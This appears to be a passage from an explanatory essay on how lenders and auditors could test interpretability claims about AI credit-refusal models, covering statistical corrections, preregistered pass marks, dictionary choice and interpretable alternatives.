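Checking subgroups separately takes even more files. If only 30 of the 300 files contain handwritten letters, the limit for those files is 9.5%, even if all 30 pass. Each subgroup needs its own 300 files for a 1% limit. To be 95% confident about five subgroups at once, the lender can require 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 passing files per subgroup.

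Few features are likely to pass such a test. In Karne's study, features missed at least 7% of English paraphrases, and a feature with a 7% miss rate would almost certainly fail at least once in 300 files. The lender could set a looser limit, such as 5%, if it can justify one. It could also have a person confirm that the file shows a missed payment before citing one, which would catch false alarms but not misses.

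### Testing many features at once

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested so many parts that some passed by chance, and it didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights, where an uncorrected analysis finds activity that seems to track whether film reviews are positive.

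A lender faces the same problem if it tests several features and cites whichever one passes. Suppose it tests 20 features that have no effect on refusals, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 features, this sets the threshold at 0.25% per feature and lowers the chance of any false pass to 4.9%.

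This affects how many controls step 5 needs. Even if none of 200 random vectors has as large an effect as the ablated feature, the lender can't report a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.5%. To reach 0.25%, it needs at least 399 random vectors for each feature.

Searching a whole dictionary requires a much stricter standard. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares the activity of 24,576 features when GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names and when it fails to. At the 5% level, about 1,200 features unrelated to success would pass by chance. The paper uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24,576 (about two in a million), the next to be below 0.05/24,575, and so on until one fails. It uses this strict method because a person then reads the description of each feature that passes.

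A lender that is only looking for leads can tolerate some false ones. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits the expected share of false leads with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with each other but add no information about the outcome. A feature passes if a classifier gives it sufficiently more weight than its copy. With a target of 10% false features among those that pass, 129 of 512 features in Pythia 70M passed as predictors of whether film reviews were positive.

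Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but failing this test doesn't prove that. Because the outcome was the sentiment of the review rather than the model's output, passing doesn't prove that the model uses a feature either. The guarantee also relies on an approximate model of how feature activity is distributed. The study kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so a rare feature like "recent missed payments" would probably not have been tested.

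### Why the pass marks must come first

An analyst who chooses the method after seeing the results is running extra tests without counting them. Suppose there are three reasonable dictionaries, two ways to ablate a feature and two ways to measure refusal, which makes 12 combinations. If the results were independent, a useless feature would have a 46% chance of passing at least one of them at the 5% level. Real results would be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

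Mahale measured how much such choices can change an explanation. The study examined circuits, sets of connections thought to produce a behaviour, in GPT-2 small on the same two-names task. Mahale combined seven kinds of choice, such as the ablation method and the measure of success, taking every option from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

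Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits carried some information, since random ones of equal size disagreed more often. The study covers one small model and one task, and doesn't test SAE features. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, so Mahale had to leave them out.

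Mahale proposes that an explanation should be good enough to file with a regulator only if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of the defensible combinations. The loosest standard in the study was 80%. Suppose 9 of the lender's 12 combinations name missed payments as the main reason for a refusal and 3 name high debt. The most common reason has a share of 75%, so it fails. The chance that two different combinations disagree is

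$$1 - \frac{9 \times 8 + 3 \times 2}{12 \times 11} \approx 0.41$$

This rule is useful because a regulator doesn't have to decide which combination is correct. But the lender draws up the list of defensible combinations, so it could pass by keeping the list short. The combinations could also agree on an inaccurate statement. In Mahale's study, all the circuits with at least 5,000 connections produced the same statement, probably because they included so much of the model that the statement could hardly vary.

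Mahale fixed the plan and thresholds before the main experiment and drafted an abstract for each possible result. A lender could likewise give the auditor a dated plan that names the dictionary, sample, controls and every pass mark. The lender could still run tests it thought of later, as long as it reported them separately.

### A worked audit that ends in rejection

Lan and colleagues illustrate their approach with a hypothetical model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks as urgent. In their example, a study claims that certain components do the reasoning. Its evidence comes from changing the key symptoms in a description, then patching one component's original activation back in to see whether the urgent label returns.

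The auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and data, and check that the changed descriptions still read naturally. They confirm that changing the symptoms makes the model miss urgent cases, then reproduce the main results on new descriptions, with every check passing so far.

The claim fails when they examine the measure of success. The study had recorded only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors compare the score for "urgent" with the score for "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect, or a negative one. Lan and colleagues don't give figures, but these invented ones show how that can happen:

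| | "Urgent" | "Non-urgent" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before restoring the component | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The probability of "urgent" rises by a third, but the model is no closer to choosing it over "non-urgent", because the component raises the probability of both answers relative to other words. A loan audit could make the same error if it measured the probability of "refuse" without comparing it with that of "approve".

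The auditors reproduce the study's results but still reject it for clinical use. They ask for a preregistered repeat with a better measure.

### Comparing dictionaries by their effects

In step 4, the lender should compare which files activate the two features and what happens when it ablates them. Similar writing directions aren't enough, because one of the features may never be active on the relevant files.

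*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test of this kind for vision models. In each of three settings, the researchers train SAEs from five seeds, sample 128 features from each and pair every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four SAEs, for 2,560 pairs per setting. They test whether an ablation carries over from one feature to its match, using a limit of 0.25 that they fixed before measuring. In one control, they swap matches between features to measure how often a wrong pair would pass.

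A lender could ablate the transferred "recent missed payments" feature and its closest match in a native SAE, then compare the effects on refusals. If the effects are similar, but mismatched pairs of features show similar effects just as often as matched pairs, the similarity is poor evidence that the two features represent the same thing.

### What stays unexplained, and when to repeat the audit

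*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting an explanation's remaining error and uncertainty along with the explanation. For a loan model, this should include how much the refusal score changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and how often no feature passes the tests. In the invented refusal from earlier, the remainder accounted for 0.7 of the refusal score and "recent missed payments" for 0.3. That explanation should fail step 6, because the remainder could contain a more important reason.

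An audit applies only to the version of the model it tested. The lender should therefore repeat the sequence of checks after any fine-tuning, compression, new prompt or vendor update, and the auditor should keep the old test files to find out what changed. The auditor also needs new files, because the applicants may change even if the model doesn't.

*Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI in wireless networks. Before deployment, the auditor finds features for the relevant concepts and tests whether decisions depend on them. The third step is to audit the system while it runs. Concepts in that field can be easier to test because some have exact definitions, such as the rule for switching a phone to another cell, whereas whether a letter admits to a missed payment can be a matter of judgement.

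### The proposal for auditable interpretability

Lan and colleagues want to offer more than a checklist, so they begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that their methods made their results impossible to compare directly.

One proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a paper. The community would use these to write and revise testing guidelines. Software would also track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the software would lower the claim's estimated reliability and alert the people following that claim.

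The tracking is the most useful part for transferred features. An explanation that cites "recent missed payments" may depend on an SAE, a label from the source model, a stitch and an ablation. If someone later found a fault in the stitch, the lender would need to know which refusals to review. It couldn't post applicants' files on a public platform, but it could keep a private record of these dependencies.

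Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that waiting would leave more unorganised research to sort out later. They are responding to researchers who may think the field is too young for standards, or that standards would discourage new methods. They also argue that practical results are not enough, because someone still has to define what it means for a method to "work" and check that the test resembles real use.

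These are reasonable replies, but the proposal is untested. The platform doesn't yet have the active users it needs, and many of the guidelines are still general. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing an audit doesn't prove a study is sound, because the audit may have left out an important test.

### Access to the model and choice of dictionary

Steps 2 to 5 require access to the decision model's activations, so an auditor who can only send in files and receive recommendations can't carry them out.

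Even the outputs can be misleading without documentation. In one of Delaunay's examples, a triage model gives the answer "immediate" a probability of 0.896 and reports a confidence of 0.632. The confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the three possible answers and doesn't mean that such answers are correct 63% of the time.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) discusses whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, even when auditors have limited access to it. The paper describes this problem as largely unsolved, even for open models. A vendor could run the auditor's code on its own computers and return only the results, but the auditor would need evidence that the vendor had tested the same model the lender uses. Comparing the tested model's recommendations with those the lender receives, on files the vendor hadn't seen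 in advance, would help, though different models could still agree on those files.

Different SAE dictionaries can describe the same decision differently, so the lender under audit can shape its explanation by choosing among them, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. The auditor should choose the dictionary, or have the lender commit to one before seeing the explanations it produces. The lender should also disclose any other dictionaries it tried.

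### Should features count as evidence?

The strongest argument for accepting features as evidence is that outputs alone can't distinguish between all possible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that different internal processes can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Two credit models might use different information but give identical recommendations on every test file, then give different ones for the next applicant. Features can also reveal something nobody thought to test, like the association between race and cocaine use that Ahsan and Wallace found. Despite the poor results for circuits, Mahale argues that auditors should measure how much weight such evidence deserves instead of treating it as worthless.

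But looking inside a model doesn't remove the ambiguity. According to the same paper, a network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for a behaviour, so an intervention can support more than one explanation. When a feature is transferred, its label or the map used to transfer it may also be wrong.

A more cautious approach is to use features only as leads. If a postcode feature is active on many refused files, the lender can change the postcodes and see whether the recommendations change. A wrong label would waste some time but wouldn't put a false reason in a notice. People who favor using features as evidence could reply that some influences are hard to edit in a file. For example, rewriting a letter to change its tone may also change its facts, so ablating the feature might be a better test. Others could reply that a credit expert would have thought of postcodes without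 an SAE.

### Interpretable models and changes to the input

The most radical alternative is to avoid opaque models. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand, not black boxes explained afterwards. If a lender can read a model's whole calculation, it doesn't need features transferred from another model to guess at the reasons for a decision.

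In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) tried a version of this on home-equity loan data. A language model wrote ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant was using more than 40% of her revolving credit, and answered them for each applicant. Logistic regression then combined the answers into a prediction. Over several rounds, the language model received the classifier's errors and replaced unhelpful questions.

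This system was right 69.0% of the time. When asked directly whether each applicant was a risk, the same language model was right 50.7% of the time, because it called 81% of applicants risky when only half were. A person can inspect all ten questions and their weights. For example, a "yes" to the question about revolving credit multiplies the odds of being a risk by about 1.9.

The comparison is less favourable to interpretable models than it looks, because the language model was a very weak baseline. Butler and colleagues also didn't test logistic regression on the original numbers, which would have been interpretable without a language model. Each test set had only about 100 applicants. For files made up of letters and notes, the lender would still depend on a language model to answer the questions correctly, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that its errors could corrupt an otherwise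 transparent system. But it is much easier to check a yes-or-no answer against a file than to check a feature inside a model.

If the lender keeps its opaque model, it can still test the reasons by changing the input. Without access to the models' weights, Delaunay removed different combinations of words and recorded how the probabilities changed. With models that answer in a single pass, testing 512 variations of one text took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds.

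Removing one word at a time can miss a reason when either of two symptoms alone would be enough for "immediate". Testing combinations and measuring log-odds instead of probabilities both help. If one symptom gives a probability of 97% and both give 99%, the second adds only 2 percentage points to the probability but about 1.1 to the log-odds. On artificial rules of this kind, using log-odds recovered 89–100% of the interactions between pairs, compared with 57–82% using probabilities.

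Removing words from a file can produce text unlike anything the model normally reads, so its response may be poor evidence of how it treats real files. A missed payment may also appear in several parts of a file, and deleting only one mention could leave the recommendation unchanged. A realistic rewrite that removes every mention is a better test, but it takes more work.

For an adverse action notice, a lender can test a fact about the applicant directly by changing it in the loan file, whatever features the model uses to represent it. A loan file contains too many combinations of facts to test them all, so a transferred feature may help the lender choose which facts to change.
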